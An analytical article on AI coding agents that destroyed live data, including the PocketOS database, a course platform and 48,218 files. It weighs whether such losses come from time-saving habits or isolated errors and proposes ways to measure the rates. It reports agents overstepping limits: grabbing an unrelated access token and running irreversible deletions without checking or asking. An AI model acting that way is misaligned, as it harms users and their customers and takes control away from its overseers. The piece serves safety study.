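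Grigorev accepts the blame. The agent had advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev also saw the agent's plan to use the delete command and found it logical. Fortune (2026) likewise attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop that led the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete.

The second case happened on 24 April at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026). The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. To fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the live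 database with a single command that took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete data. Railway, the hosting company, offered tokens with narrower permissions but acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026) that its setup process did not make the choice clear. Deletions through its website could be undone for 48 hours, while the agent's route deleted the data immediately. Crane initially had to restore a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered all the data.

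The evidence for the third case is weaker. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* (2026) relies on a developer's since-deleted Reddit post, which said Claude Code had erased 48,218 files. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (2026), the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained links to folders elsewhere, treated the links as ordinary folders, and deleted the live files in the linked folders.

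Such reports involve more than one company's models. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent describes asking it to delete unnecessary files in one project and losing about 700 gigabytes from the rest of the computer.

### A time-saving habit or an isolated error?

A tail-risk strategy brings some benefit in ordinary runs and becomes dangerous again when the same conditions return, while an isolated error does neither. All three agents left out a check that would have taken time:

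| Case | What the agent did | What this usually saves | Why it was disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course platform | Deleted everything on a list without checking the list | Removing items one by one | The list described the live platform |
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume on a guess | Waiting for the user's answer | The deletion also affected the live system |
| 48,218 files | Deleted folders without checking for links | A trial run | Some links led to live files |

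The PocketOS case looks most like a habit of solving problems without asking. An agent that does this with small problems is usually faster and more convenient, and training that rewards completed tasks could encourage the habit. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. This is plausible, but the agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question that assumed fault, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

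The course-platform case is more ambiguous. Using Terraform to remove what Terraform created is often good practice, and a human expert approved it. The agent had also recommended the safer design earlier, which doesn't suggest a general tendency to cut corners.

Mishandling a link, on the other hand, looks like an error because it brings no benefit. The CyberSec Guru describes a clearer example from the Mythic Society, which runs a project to preserve inscriptions in Bengaluru. Claude Code wrote a command to empty a cache folder but made a mistake with the quotation marks, which saved no time. The computer replaced the folder's name with nothing before running the command, so the command became an instruction to delete everything instead of just that folder's contents.

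One incident can involve both an error and a habit. The wrong quotation marks were an error, but running a delete command without testing it may be a habit. Better knowledge of the command language would prevent the error but would not change the habit.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written by a maker of database software, argues that such disasters are failures of the tools instead of the agents. The tools certainly made the losses larger, because Crane's token had far too many permissions and Grigorev's database was too easy to delete. But that doesn't rule out dangerous habits in the agents.

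### The missing denominators

An investigator can't call the behaviour a habit without knowing how often agents skip the check when nothing goes wrong. Every disaster in the table involved a missing check, but this would be true whether agents skip checks all the time or only once in 10,000 deletions. Incident reports rarely include the harmless cases, because people don't usually write about a shortcut that only saved two minutes. Hedge fund investors have the opposite problem, since they mostly see the records of funds that haven't collapsed yet.

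Even a large collection of incidents doesn't give a failure rate without the number of sessions it came from. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), by the data-security company Cyera, gathers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The rate would be about 1 in 5,000 if these came from a million comparable sessions, and about 1 in 5 million if they came from a billion. The true number of incidents is also unknown, since many companies have good reasons not to disclose them.

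Without knowing the disaster rate, nobody can tell whether skipping the check is worthwhile on average. Suppose a check takes one minute and a disaster loses 1,000 hours of work. Skipping the check then saves time overall if fewer than one unchecked deletion in 60,000 causes a disaster. To show this with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 180,000 unchecked deletions without a disaster, including deletions in the unusual setups where disasters happen. The average may also be the wrong standard, because the person who saves the minute is not always the one who loses the data. In the PocketOS case, customers of car-rental companies arrived to collect vehicles, and the staff had no record of their bookings.

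Incident counts alone don't allow a fair comparison between agents, or between agents and people, who also delete databases by mistake. One company's agent could have more reported incidents because it is less careful, because more people use it, or because its users give it more access. A useful comparison would measure the share of deletions that were harmful, both for each agent and for human engineers doing similar work.

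Developers could answer part of the question by rebuilding the system as it was just before the deletion, with copied data, and running the agent from that point 100 times. If it deleted the database in 60 runs, the behaviour would be a repeatable response to the situation, whereas if it did so in only one, chance would have played a larger part. They could then run the agent in similar but harmless situations to see whether the shortcut normally saves time. None of the accounts of these incidents reports such an experiment.

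Hosting companies may be able to collect the missing numbers more easily. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its system so that deletions by any route can be undone for 48 hours. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. Both measures limit damage from either a habit or an error, but Railway's also leaves a record of near misses. If a company logged which deletions agents made and which of those users reversed, it could estimate how often agents delete the wrong thing before another database is lost.
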